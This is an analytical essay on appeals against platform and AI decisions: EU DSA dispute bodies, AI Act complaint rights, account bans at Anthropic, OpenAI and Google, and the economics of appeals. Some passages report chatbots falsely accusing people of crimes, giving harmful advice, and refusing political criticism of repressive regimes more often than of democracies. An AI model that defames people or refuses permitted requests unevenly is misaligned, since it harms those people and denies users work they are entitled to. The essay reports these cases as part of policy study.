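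When the Centre did see the content, it agreed with the platform about two-thirds of the time. In one Dutch case it upheld TikTok's suspension of a user who had praised throwing a brick into someone's flat. The 35 percent overturn rate could be too low for suspensions as a whole if platforms mainly supply evidence when they expect to win. It could also be too high, since platforms say they cannot find the content in some cases, and the suspensions in those cases are not necessarily doubtful.

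Platforms give several reasons for not taking part, usually in template replies, some of which the ODS Network reproduces. In one, the platform writes that Article 21 does not apply because it acted on the user's "behaviour" and not on information she had posted. The argument has a basis in the text, because Article 20 covers decisions taken on the grounds that information a user provided is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. The bodies accept the argument in some cases, such as those involving accounts that spread malware or use false followers to inflate their popularity.

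But the argument does not fit every account closed for a pattern of conduct. If a platform suspends someone after five strikes, each strike followed a judgement about a particular post, and mistakes about two of the posts make the suspension a mistake too. Impersonation usually consists of a name, a photograph and some posts, which are all information. The bodies want platforms to prove that only signals unrelated to content led to a suspension. Otherwise, a platform could avoid review by relabelling a case.

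Some platforms also refuse to engage once a temporary penalty has ended, arguing that no dispute remains. In the Network's example, a user posted about a candidate's merits six days before an election. The platform took the post down the next day, put it back two days after the vote, and then refused to engage because the restriction had expired. By then a ruling could not have made the post visible before the vote, but it could still have removed any strike left on the account, and it would have recorded a mistake that the platform would otherwise never have to explain.

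Platforms also cite privacy. In October 2025 the Centre reported that it had received no content from YouTube and had been able to decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about it, according to Dawn. YouTube replied that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards YouTube needed before sharing users' data (Black Belt News Network, *The dispute settlement body, Appeals Centre Europe*). The concern is reasonable in principle, because a disputed comment often appears in a thread with the names and views of other people, who did not ask the Centre, a company in Dublin, to read them.

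The bodies answer that the DSA's duty of good faith gives platforms a legal basis under the GDPR for sharing the material, and that a separate agreement may be useful but platforms cannot require one. YouTube and the Centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has sent its first pieces of disputed content, so privacy delayed the sharing but did not rule it out. YouTube still maintains that the DSA does not cover comments because they are an "ancillary" feature. The Network asked regulators in May 2026 to reject that view.

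### Whether platforms carry out the rulings

The Centre rarely learns what happens after it rules. It communicated more than 1,000 decisions on the three organisations' cases to the platforms and knows of only a handful that they carried out. In March 2026 another non-profit, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of racist posts about a Champions League match. The Centre had reviewed 20 by the time of its report and overturned Meta's decisions on all of them, but several were still on Instagram. In one successful case, Meta restored a Czech photographer's nude picture, with the nipples blurred as its rules require, about three months after the complaint.

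User Rights asks platforms in a standard way whether they have followed its rulings, so its figures are more reliable. Eder and colleagues report that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of the proceedings it concluded in 2025. Users won many of these by default. In disputes over restricted content where the platform should have supplied the material, User Rights decided 66 percent on the basis of missing information, almost always for the user. In cases that received a substantive legal review, it rejected the platform's assessment 72.1 percent of the time.

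User Rights measures results in two ways. The first is the share of cases in which the platform ends up treating the content as User Rights thinks it should. This was about 90 percent at TikTok and 13 percent at Meta. It overstates how often platforms obey rulings against them, because it includes cases that User Rights decided for the platform, which required the platform to do nothing. The second is the share of complainants who got what they wanted, such as having their post restored or a reported post removed, either through a ruling or because the platform conceded. This was 69 percent at TikTok, 53 percent at LinkedIn and below 7 percent at Meta.

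Meta has a possible defence for ignoring default decisions, which contain no judgement about the post or the account. A company that suspended someone for fraud might reasonably refuse to reinstate him when the only ground is a missed deadline. But this cannot explain why platforms ignored most of the 1,000 rulings on the campaign groups' cases, because the Centre examined the posts in all of them.

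Gradoni and Ortolani argued in *Vying for the Scales* that platforms should have an interest in cooperating because they have to pay. The fee does not give them that incentive when they owe the same amount whether they stay silent or answer carefully. A platform that withholds a post from the dispute settlement body also has little to fear from a default decision when it can disregard the outcome, whereas a UK bank that withholds documents risks a binding ruling against it.

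The ODS Network interprets good faith as requiring two things of a platform after a ruling. The platform must say whether it will carry out the ruling and, if it will not, give reasons specific to the case. It should also comply unless it has a compelling reason not to, such as a clear error by the body. The first duty is easy to defend, because Article 21 requires platforms to engage "with a view to resolving the dispute" and a silent refusal does not help resolve it. The second would come close to making rulings binding, which the EU's lawmakers chose not to do.

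Nearly all of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the system. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice to platforms. Thomas Hughes, who defends the system in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026), runs Appeals Centre Europe. Sullivan and colleagues write from the perspective of the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry group whose members pay the bodies' fees. The case counts are probably sound, since the bodies must also report to their regulators. The conclusions call for more caution, including the claim by Eder and colleagues that the overturn figures show why automated moderation needs external review.

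### Does the system reward bodies that favour users?

Daniel Holznagel, a German lawyer, has long argued that the design of Article 21 encourages bias. The user chooses the body, the platform pays for each case, and the body needs cases to survive. Suppose two bodies charge platforms €500 per case and are free to users, but one rules for users in 70 percent of reviewed cases and the other in 50 percent. Users who know this will go to the first. If that moves 1,000 cases a year, the second loses €500,000 in annual fees and must either become more generous or close. This can happen even if every adjudicator is honest. The risk is the opposite when American health plans choose their own medical reviewers, because the plan pays the reviewer and can also take its business elsewhere.

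There is already evidence that competition for users changes how the bodies behave, at least on price. Sullivan and colleagues found that all three bodies that had announced or charged a user fee dropped it. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never collected it. The Italian body listed a €10 fee but abandoned it in practice. Hungary's regulator dropped its fee of about €10 in March 2026. Its official reason was to remove a barrier to access, but two other bodies were taking disputes in Hungarian for free at the time.

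The idea behind Article 21 drew on an experiment that included a user fee. In 2018 and 2019, the researchers Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec had people play a laboratory game that simulated content moderation. The platform's decisions became more accurate when complainants could go to an outside body whose rulings bound the platform. Complainants paid a non-trivial fee, which they got back only if they won, and the platform paid the body only when it lost.

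The fee discouraged weak complaints. A user who would pay €20 to have a post back might face a €5 fee that she recovers if she wins. With a 10 percent chance of success, she can expect to gain €2 and lose €4.50, so she does not complain. With a 50 percent chance, she can expect to gain €10 and lose €2.50, so she does. Without a fee, she would complain in both cases. The platform in the experiment paid only for its errors, so correct decisions saved it money. Under the Italian price list, a platform pays €500 whether its decision was right or wrong, so accuracy saves it money only if it leads to fewer complaints.

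Sullivan and colleagues conclude that the system now rewards quantity, although it was meant to improve quality. Their criticism of the fee structure is better supported than the claim that weak complaints have overwhelmed the bodies. User Rights rejected 4,281 of its 8,749 cases in 2025 as inadmissible, and Appeals Centre Europe turned away nearly half. ADR Center charges platforms nothing for such cases, so the bodies bear much of the cost of poor complaints. A fee would also deter some people with good cases, particularly those who are poor or unsure of the rules. The user in the example cannot know her chances as precisely as the calculation implies.

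The bodies' defenders answer the charge of bias partly by pointing to certification. A body that bends its rulings to attract users would breach the requirement of impartiality, and its coordinator could close it. Holznagel himself, comparing the first four bodies in Verfassungsblog (2024), found that they seemed to be serious organisations. A coordinator can easily check whether adjudicators' pay depends on results, but it is harder to notice a body becoming slightly more generous to users each year, especially as each country supervises its own bodies and sees only part of the market.

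The cap on fees also weakens the bodies' incentive to attract cases, since a body that may charge no more than its costs cannot profit from extra ones. It does not remove the incentive, because the bodies still need cases to pay salaries. ADR Center's €500 fee is based on about two hours of work, and a default decision, which only records the platform's silence, should take much less. The bodies insist that platforms must pay for default decisions and that only regulators should judge whether fees are reasonable. Regulators could reasonably ask for a lower fee in these cases, provided it stays high enough that platforms do not save money by staying silent.

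Defenders can also point out that a platform is free to ignore a biased ruling, although it still has to pay the body's fees. This gives the bodies a reason to be careful, since they have to persuade the platform to comply. That reason disappears if the platform rejects almost every ruling, as Meta appears to do with User Rights.

Platforms do win cases when the bodies see the material, which is the best evidence against a strong bias towards users. Appeals Centre Europe upheld the platform's decision in 1,193 of the cases it reviewed, or 41 percent. It agreed with platforms in 69 percent of disputes over misinformation they had left up, and in all 19 disputes over restricted goods. But nobody knows what the right percentage would have been, so these figures cannot rule out a milder bias.

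Frequent complainants would probably cause the tilt. A person who loses one account has little idea which body is more generous, and the published overturn rates are hard to compare because they cover different platforms, languages and kinds of dispute. An organisation with hundreds of cases can learn which body tends to agree with it. Three organisations brought more than a third of the cases that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed, so their preferences could matter a good deal.

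Regulators could test for bias by sending the same sample of disputes to several bodies and comparing their decisions. They could also remove the incentive for bias by assigning cases at random among bodies with the right language and expertise, as many American states do with medical reviewers. Users could no longer choose a body because it works in Slovak or knows the law on deepfakes, but matching cases by language and expertise would keep most of that benefit.

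### A start-up grant from the Oversight Board's trust

Appeals Centre Europe has faced the opposite suspicion, that it might favour Meta. It started with a one-off grant from the Oversight Board's trust, which Meta funds. Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board Trust Launches EU Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement Service* noted that Hughes, the Centre's chief executive, was previously the Board's director.

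Meta cannot reclaim the grant, and Ireland's regulator certified the Centre as financially independent. The Centre's decisions also show no obvious favour to Meta. In reviewed cases about posts left up, it overturned 64 percent of Meta's decisions (Facebook and Instagram combined), compared with 63 percent of TikTok's and 53 percent of YouTube's. For removed posts, the rate was 52 percent for Meta and 49 percent for TikTok. The cases differ between platforms, so small gaps mean little, but if the Centre were protecting the original source of its money, one would expect it to overturn Meta's decisions less often than the other platforms'.

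The Centre's present income is a better reason for concern. About 82 percent of its eligible disputes in the year to March 2026 concerned Meta's platforms, so most of its fees must come from one company. Meta owes them by law and cannot take its disputes elsewhere, but it could still pay late or contest the invoices. The ODS Network stresses in its paper how much the bodies depend on prompt payment. A compulsory levy, which every firm pays whether or not it has complaints, protects the UK ombudsman against this. Article 21 contains no levy, although it allows member states to support certified bodies or set up their own.

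### How the Commission has responded

The European Commission supervises the largest platforms under the DSA and can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover, so it could enforce their duty to engage with dispute settlement bodies in good faith. The Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, conducted by outside researchers and published on 13 November 2026, found that the system works and is developing, but that its effectiveness depends on clearer law and better cooperation. The study identified five problem areas, including the exchange of case material, fees and the implementation of rulings. It did not assess whether any platform had broken the law.

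The Commission has acted more firmly on platforms' internal complaint handling. On 30 November it made commitments by Meta legally binding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta has four months to simplify its internal complaints process and to put its tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks, down from between 11 and 20. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) called the improvements superficial and noted that wrongful account suspensions remain a problem.

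Making internal complaints easier could bring more people to the outside bodies, because platforms have to mention those bodies when they answer a complaint. Many users now never find them. The ODS Network describes one platform that hides the information behind a link labelled for people in the EU, which opens a banner with another link. Appeals Centre Europe received 23 cases on the day it opened in November 2024, and 128 cases from 22 countries on 28 May 2026, the day it published its report.

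On 4 December 2026 the Commission invited the public to send evidence for its evaluation of the DSA, which will cover out-of-court dispute settlement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026). The evaluation could reopen the questions of user fees and binding rulings. The two are linked, because a user has little reason to pay even €5 for a ruling that the platform will probably ignore.

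## Complaints against AI companies themselves

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and also operate the chatbots, so none of them can blame a supplier for a bad decision. A fault in one of their systems can affect millions of users.

Complaints against AI companies vary widely. A company's software may close someone's account, or its chatbot may tell others something false about a person or give a user harmful advice.

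### Closed accounts

Anthropic monitors the use of Claude partly with classifiers that are themselves versions of Claude. Each checks for a particular kind of violation during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). If Anthropic concludes that a user has broken its rules, it can warn, suspend or ban them.

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that banned users can log in and fill in an appeal form, which the company's Safeguards team reviews. The same team designs the detection systems, so it judges complaints about its own work. Banned users can still download their data, though Anthropic may limit the export depending on the violation.

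Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals succeed. The figures below come from Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026).

| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,000 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 2.9% | 10.6% |
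| Share of all bans overturned | 0.14% | 0.37% |

The success rate of appeals more than tripled in a year. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more carefully or banned a different mix of people. The 2026 page lists more grounds for a ban, including breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported countries, while the 2025 page mentions only the usage policy.

The 42,000 reversals imply an error rate of at least 0.37 percent, leaving aside appeals against earlier bans. If the people who did not appeal had cases as strong as those who did, the rate would be 10.6 percent, or about 1.2 million accounts. The true number is probably well below that, because spammers who open accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal.

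OpenAI's help page on deactivated accounts lists similar grounds for a ban and tells users to appeal through a link in the notification email or an online form. OpenAI promises that its own team will respond "as promptly as possible", but the page gives no deadline and mentions no outside body. The headline figures on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page concern child safety and government requests for data. OpenAI covers complaints in the yearly reports that EU law requires.

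Some users report that OpenAI closed accounts by mistake on 5 June 2026. In a forum post titled *Account Suspension Appeal*, a student wrote that OpenAI had admitted the error to others and restored their accounts, while his appeals had gone unanswered for days. Another user received a rejection that he took to be automated, and the reply on the forum advised him to appeal again (*Account Deactivated*). Nobody outside OpenAI can verify these reports. If they are accurate, OpenAI could have used its own records to find everyone affected, without waiting for appeals.

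Users of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, can also appeal through a form. *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban* (2026) is by a user who expected an answer within 72 hours and was still waiting after 90 hours. He had found an outside program connected to his account, although he did not use it. *Antigravity ban for unintentional ToS violation via Claude Code CLI* describes a second user who sent the form three times without a reply. He admitted using an outside program for about an hour but had not known this broke the rules.

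An outside reviewer would probably reject both appeals if it asked only whether Google had followed its own terms. If it also asked whether Google had treated the appellants fairly, as the UK's financial ombudsman does with banks, it might find that a warning would have been enough.

### Who outside the company can review a ban

ChatGPT users in the EU may not be able to appeal a closed account to the dispute settlement bodies created by the Digital Services Act (DSA). Article 21 gives access to those bodies to users of online platforms, meaning services that store what users post and spread it to the public. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the Act's strictest rules, but as a search engine, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as platforms the same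 day, so their users clearly have this right.

Article 21 of the DSA probably does not cover a ban for what someone typed in a private conversation with a chatbot, because the conversation reaches nobody else. It may cover features that let users publish things. OpenAI cites Article 24(1), a reporting duty for online platforms, as one basis for its 2025 report, which suggests it regards part of its service as a platform. Anthropic accepts that the DSA covers some features of Claude.ai. A banned user might therefore have to find out which feature led to the ban before she knows whether she can appeal to an outside body. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission has begun supervising ChatGPT.

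A data protection authority is the other body that could hear these appeals. If software alone closed the account and the closure seriously affected the user, Article 22 of the GDPR may entitle her to human review. A freelance programmer who loses her main tool has a stronger claim than someone who used the chatbot for recipes. The authority could order the company to review the ban properly or to give the user her data, but it has no obvious power to restore an account that the company closed for a valid reason.

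### False statements about a person

A chatbot may say something false about a person who has never used it and so has no account to appeal from. For example, ChatGPT might tell a parent that a local teacher was convicted of theft. The teacher would find out only if the parent told him, and he might get a different answer if he asked ChatGPT the same question.

OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page explains how people in the EU can report illegal content, which could include defamation. But OpenAI cannot correct a false statement about the teacher as easily as a bank corrects a file, because the model has no entry for him that an employee could edit. OpenAI can filter answers that contain his name, but this may also block true statements about him and about other people with the same name.

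A data protection authority could take up the teacher's complaint, since the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets people demand that a company correct or erase it. In March 2025 noyb filed such a complaint in Norway for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. Holmen would have to go to court for damages.

Defamation cases are hard to win. In May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer had not believed it, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

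Whoever hears such a complaint has to test the chatbot many times, because its answers vary. If the false claim appears in 3 percent of answers, a reviewer who asks once has a 97 percent chance of missing it. After the company reports a fix, the reviewer should again ask repeatedly. If the claim appears in none of 1,000 new answers, the reviewer can be about 95 percent confident that it appears in fewer than 0.3 percent of answers to that question. Other wordings of the question might still produce the claim, so the reviewer would need to try several.

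### Harmful advice

Users can report a harmful answer, but they may hear nothing back. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's EU reporting form using an account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes the reports the group made from this account about harmful content on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. The test was small, and OpenAI may have improved the form since Brandstätter (2025) described the test more than a year ago in *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*. The DSA lets users complain to national regulators about breaches of the Act, so a user whose report goes unanswered can complain to one of them.

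Even if the company responded promptly to such a report, it would change the chatbot but not compensate someone the advice had already harmed. The specialist bodies cannot help either. The UK's financial ombudsman has no power over advice from a general chatbot, and American medical reviewers rule only on what insurers will pay for.

Courts can award damages. Suzanne Nossel, a member of Meta's Oversight Board, noted early in 2026 that users were bringing more and more lawsuits over deaths and other harms they blame on chatbots. A family may sue over a death, but few people will hire a lawyer to recover a €200 penalty for a tax deadline they missed because of a chatbot's advice.

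### What the EU's AI Act adds

Articles 77, 85 and 86 of the AI Act give people and public bodies some new powers, but not the power to reverse a decision.

Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces it. The authority has to take the complaint into account in its work, but the complainant has no right under the Act to a ruling on her own case. The Act contains no general duty to treat chatbot users fairly or to tell the truth about people, so a complaint about an unfair ban or a chatbot's false claim that someone has a criminal conviction would seldom qualify.

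Article 85 should be more useful to people protected by one of the Act's bans. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, prohibits systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Someone who finds such images of herself could ask the authority to act against the company, but not to award her compensation.

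If an organisation makes a decision about a person based on a high-risk AI system and it seriously affects her, Article 86 gives her the right to have the operator explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits. The woman whose bank refused her a loan could therefore use Article 86 if the scoring software meets the Act's definition of AI, but someone banned from a chatbot normally could not. The article does not make the operator reconsider its decision, and it applies only where EU law does not already give the same right, as Article 15 of the GDPR often does.

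The omnibus has made the starting date of Article 86 uncertain. The Council adopted the amendments on 29 June 2026, and they took effect on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). They moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into products to 2 August 2028. SCL's summary of the deal does not mention Article 86, which is in the Act's enforcement chapter, separate from the duties the omnibus postponed.

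Read literally, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and if the delay extends to the provisions that define which systems are high-risk, an operator can argue that nobody has the right to an explanation until December 2027. The operator also has less to explain, because the duties to document and log these systems have not begun. A refused borrower would be safer relying on the GDPR until then.

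Article 77 helps people only indirectly. It lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, obtain documents that companies keep under the Act. If the documents do not settle whether someone's rights were infringed, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to test the system.

Ireland has designated nine such bodies, among them the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC). IHREC's *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025) lists the facts these bodies need, including where the data came from and how error rates differ between protected groups, which a single appeal rarely reveals.

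The Commission also objected to a part of the omnibus proposal that would have made these bodies request documents through the market surveillance authority instead of directly from companies, because it feared delays and refusals. But the proposal also had advantages, since it expressly required the authority to grant access and extended Article 77 beyond high-risk systems.

### The Oversight Board's approach to AI companies

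Governments have created no appeals body for chatbot users, so members of Meta's Oversight Board have proposed their own model. In February 2026 the Board published Nossel's post *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, about the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have. She praised Anthropic for writing down its aims but objected that the constitution gives users no rights, appeals or outside review. She wanted users to have clear rules, notice and explanations when a decision materially affects them, and ways to contest harmful answers, unexplained refusals and patterns of error.

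Users can appeal if Anthropic closes their account, but not if Claude refuses to answer a political question, so Nossel's criticism applies mainly to what Claude writes. Anthropic describes the appeals process in its support pages, not in its constitution. Nossel suggested that when Claude refuses such a question, it should explain why and say whether a less restrictive answer was possible. The views were her own, and Board members have an interest in finding the Board more work.

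The Oversight Board began talks with Meta in autumn 2025 about working for other companies, which would require changes to the Board's governing documents. In April 2026, Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reported that, according to a source, some AI companies had privately signalled that they were open to the idea. Co-chair Paolo Carozza had described the discussions with AI companies as "really preliminary" and did not name the companies. Meta had not agreed to the changes.

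Meta has reason to hesitate because Board members have been briefed on how its moderation systems work and want to advise companies that now compete with it. Meta readily amended the documents when the Board's trust wanted to fund Appeals Centre Europe, which did not compete with Meta. Platformer reported that the options under discussion in the spring included a new entity that would do similar work for other platforms.

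Meta renewed the Oversight Board's funding in May, but Quartz (2026) reported that the question of AI companies remained unresolved. The Board has since concentrated on research and advice. In July it published a study of models from companies including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The models refused requests for political criticism of repressive regimes more than twice as often as requests for criticism of more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026). A single user's complaint could not have uncovered that pattern, because finding it required comparing many requests.

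The Board is also preparing a white paper on chatbots for 13- to 17-year-olds (*Governing Chatbots for 13*, Oversight Board, 2026). On 1 October it announced guidance on moderating social media with language models (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, Oversight Board, 2026) and published its open letter to AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have no obligation to respond to any of this.

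### Proposals for an AI ombudsman

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Oxford, called for a trusted third party that could audit algorithms, according to ITPro's *Calls for watchdog to prevent AI discrimination*. They had found that even in Germany and Austria, companies usually had to disclose only general information about how they reached a decision. A third party could inspect a company's confidential information and tell a rejected applicant whether the company had treated her fairly.

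The Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on trade secrets in credit scoring moved European law some way towards the researchers' proposal for a body that could go in and examine systems. But somebody must still complain or sue first.

Recent proposals mostly concern bodies attached to AI companies. In July 2026, Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, both Oversight Board members, asked those companies in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026) to create independent bodies that publish reasoned decisions, some of them binding. They wanted funding that a company cannot take back and fixed terms for members, whom the company could remove only for cause. They argued that legislation is too slow to be enough on its own.

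Anthropic's existing safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has been found inadequate. The trust appoints a majority of the company's directors, but its agreement is secret, shareholders can override it, and it hears no complaints from users.

In *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (Just Security, 2026), another Board member wants funding to come from an industry-wide fund instead of a single company. This would avoid the Oversight Board's problem of depending on one payer. If contributions were voluntary, however, a company that disliked a ruling could stop paying.

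Under a rival proposal, excerpted in the online digest The Living Library, AI companies would build internal courts to interpret the rules for models case by case. The rulings would accumulate into a kind of common law. Such a court might make a chatbot's refusals more consistent, but the company would still be judging itself.

Much of the wider debate concerns the risks of powerful AI rather than appeals. Pielemeier's *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (2026) compares four open letters on AI governance and finds that all of them treat independent oversight as essential, though few people signed more than one. One of the letters, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks companies to let independent evaluators work inside them and not to tie the evaluators' pay to their findings. These evaluators might discover that a company's software bans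 innocent people, but a banned user could not appeal to them.

A public ombudsman for chatbot users would be affordable if few people took their complaints that far. About 356,000 appeals to Anthropic failed in the first half of 2026. At that rate, if 1 percent went on to an outside body, it would receive about 7,100 cases a year, fewer than Appeals Centre Europe decided in its last reporting year. At the €500 per case that Italy's dispute settlement body charges, they would cost Anthropic about €3.6 million a year. If 10 percent went on, the body would receive about 71,000 cases a year, a third of what the UK's financial ombudsman handles. A free service might well attract that many if people could use AI to write their complaints.

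### Why a general body might do worse

An ombudsman for every decision that involves AI, including loans, insurance and benefits, would be much harder to justify, because these disputes are seldom mainly about AI. A patient denied a scan needs a doctor to judge whether the scan is necessary, and someone who owes the state money needs a lawyer who knows benefit law. A general ombudsman would have to hire all these specialists or defer to the bodies that already employ them.

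A new AI ombudsman would also need legal powers in each field. An American review organisation can make an insurer pay because health insurance law requires the insurer to obey its decision. Without such powers, the ombudsman could only make recommendations, like the Dutch ombudsman whom the tax authority ignored for two years.

Limiting an ombudsman to AI would also cause problems. An AI ombudsman could not have heard complaints from victims of Robodebt, which used arithmetic and no AI, even though the harm was the same as if AI had been used. In every case, the ombudsman would first have to establish that AI had played a part, and an operator could delay a case by denying this, much as some platforms escape review by attributing a suspension to "behaviour".

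These objections do not apply to a narrower body that hears only complaints about chatbots, since there is no specialist body for it to displace. It would still have to decide which complaints to take. A user who objects to a ban needs someone to review her conversations and the company's rules. Someone harmed by a chatbot's medical advice needs a doctor's opinion, and someone a chatbot has defamed needs a remedy that changes what it tells everyone who asks about him.

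The existing bodies could also share technical staff. A financial ombudsman, a medical reviewer and a data protection authority each handle too few cases about software to keep specialists busy, but a shared unit could test a model for any of them and leave the ruling to the body that knows the field. The unit would need a legal right to demand the model and its records. Most of these bodies have no such right today when the developer is not a party to the dispute.

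## How appeals change what operators and developers do

An appeal can correct one decision. Whether the operator then makes fewer mistakes depends partly on how much those mistakes cost it, which can be surprisingly little.

### What a wrong decision costs

Suppose, with invented figures, that a travel insurer uses software to assess claims worth £300 each. In one year it refuses 100,000 claims, 8,000 of them wrongly. Of the 8,000 customers wrongly refused, 3 percent (240) appeal to an outside body and 80 percent of those win, so appeals correct 192 errors, or 2.4 percent of the wrongful refusals. The outside body charges the insurer £650 per case, win or lose, a little less than the UK's financial ombudsman charges.

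The insurer pays £57,600 to the 192 winners and £156,000 in fees, which averages £26.70 for each of the 8,000 wrong refusals. Each wrong refusal saved it £300, so it gains an average of £273.30 from each one. In general, the average cost of a wrong decision is a(wr + f), where a is the share of wrongly treated people who appeal, w is the share of those appeals that succeed, r is the remedy and f is the fee.

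If one ruling requires the insurer to repay all 8,000 customers, whether or not they appealed, the average cost becomes r + af, or £319.50. The insurer then loses money on its mistakes.

| Change to the example | Average cost of a wrong refusal |
|---|---|
| None | £26.70 |
| 6% of wrongly refused customers appeal, not 3% | £53.40 |
| The fee doubles to £1,300 | £46.20 |
| The remedy doubles to £600 | £33.90 |
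| The insurer pays the fee only when it loses | £22.80 |
| One ruling covers all 8,000 customers | £319.50 |

Doubling the appeal rate doubles the cost, because the rate multiplies both the fee and the remedy. Doubling the remedy adds only £7.20, because so few people receive it. Without a wider ruling, the insurer would break even on its mistakes only if about 34 percent of the wrongly refused customers appealed, or if the fee rose to £9,760.

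Some operators have a reason to improve their software even if nobody appeals. A lender that turns away a good borrower, for example, loses the interest she would have paid. The incentive to leave errors alone is strongest where a refusal saves the operator money, as it does for insurers and benefit agencies.

An insurer that pays a fee for every appeal, win or lose, also pays for unfounded complaints. Suppose 1 percent of the 92,000 customers it rightly refused also appeal, and all of them lose. Their 920 cases cost the insurer £598,000 in fees, almost three times what its wrong refusals cost. Halving its errors would save £106,800, only 13 percent of a total bill of £811,600. If the insurer paid the fee only when it lost, the bill would fall to £182,400 and depend entirely on its mistakes. But a host that earned money only by ruling against operators would have a reason to do so more often.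 The flat fee also gives the insurer a reason to explain its correct refusals, since a customer who understands why she was refused is less likely to appeal.

### Why a threat of appeal might improve decisions

In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), the economist Steven Shavell examines why legal systems offer a second hearing instead of spending the money on a better first one. He argues that losing parties have information about mistaken decisions that the system can use at little expense. If people with good cases appeal and others do not, the higher tribunal hears only a small share of cases, and those are the ones most likely to contain errors.

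*A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* points out that, in the argument, only people with legitimate appeals bring them. In the insurer's case, 79 percent of the appeals are unfounded. A customer who sees neither the data nor the rule often cannot tell whether the software made a mistake. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, suggests screening weak cases. Appeals would be unavailable when the chance of success is below some level, and when it is in a middle range, the appeals court would first decide whether to hear the case.

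Software also weakens the case for spending money on appeals instead of on better first decisions. A court has to pay for extra care in every trial, but an insurer that repairs a faulty data feed pays once and improves every later decision.

The threat of an appeal can also bring a decision closer to the correct one, even if nobody appeals. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) models an adjudicator who would privately prefer a decision that differs from the correct one, and an appeals court that would impose the correct one if asked. The same reasoning applies to an insurer that owes a customer £500 but wants to pay as little as possible. If an appeal would cost her £40 in time and trouble, she will appeal against any offer below £460, so the insurer offers £460 and she doesn't appeal.

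Each extra stage of appeal lets the first decision move further from the correct one. If the customer must spend £40 on the insurer's internal review and then £60 on the outside body, the insurer can offer £400 without prompting her to appeal. In the simplest version of the model, making appeals free removes the gap between the first decision and the correct one. When the adjudicator cannot predict who will appeal, some people do appeal, and a larger penalty for being overruled brings decisions closer to the correct one. The cost of the appeals can then exceed their benefit.

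The model assumes that the customer knows what the appeals body would decide. A customer who does not know that she should have received £500 will not appeal against an offer of £100.

Shavell also compares appeals with random checks. Let G be what the adjudicator gains from a wrong decision, p the chance that an inspector checks it, and k the penalty if the inspector finds it wrong. The checks deter wrong decisions if (1 − p)G is no larger than pk. For the insurer, G is £300. The penalty must be at least £14,700 if inspectors check 2 percent of refusals, or £1,200 if they check 20 percent.

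Shavell finds that either appeals or inspections can work better. The advantage of appeals is that informed people bring them, whereas inspectors choose cases without that information. Automation shrinks this advantage, because the people affected know less and an inspector can rerun thousands of stored decisions with little effort. Rerunning a decision reveals whether the software misapplied a rule, but not whether the data were false.

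### Correcting cases or governing the system

Even an outside body that never made a mistake would leave 7,760 of the insurer's 8,000 wrong refusals in place, because those customers did not appeal. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues more broadly in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that correcting individual errors cannot govern a system as large and changeable as a platform's moderation.

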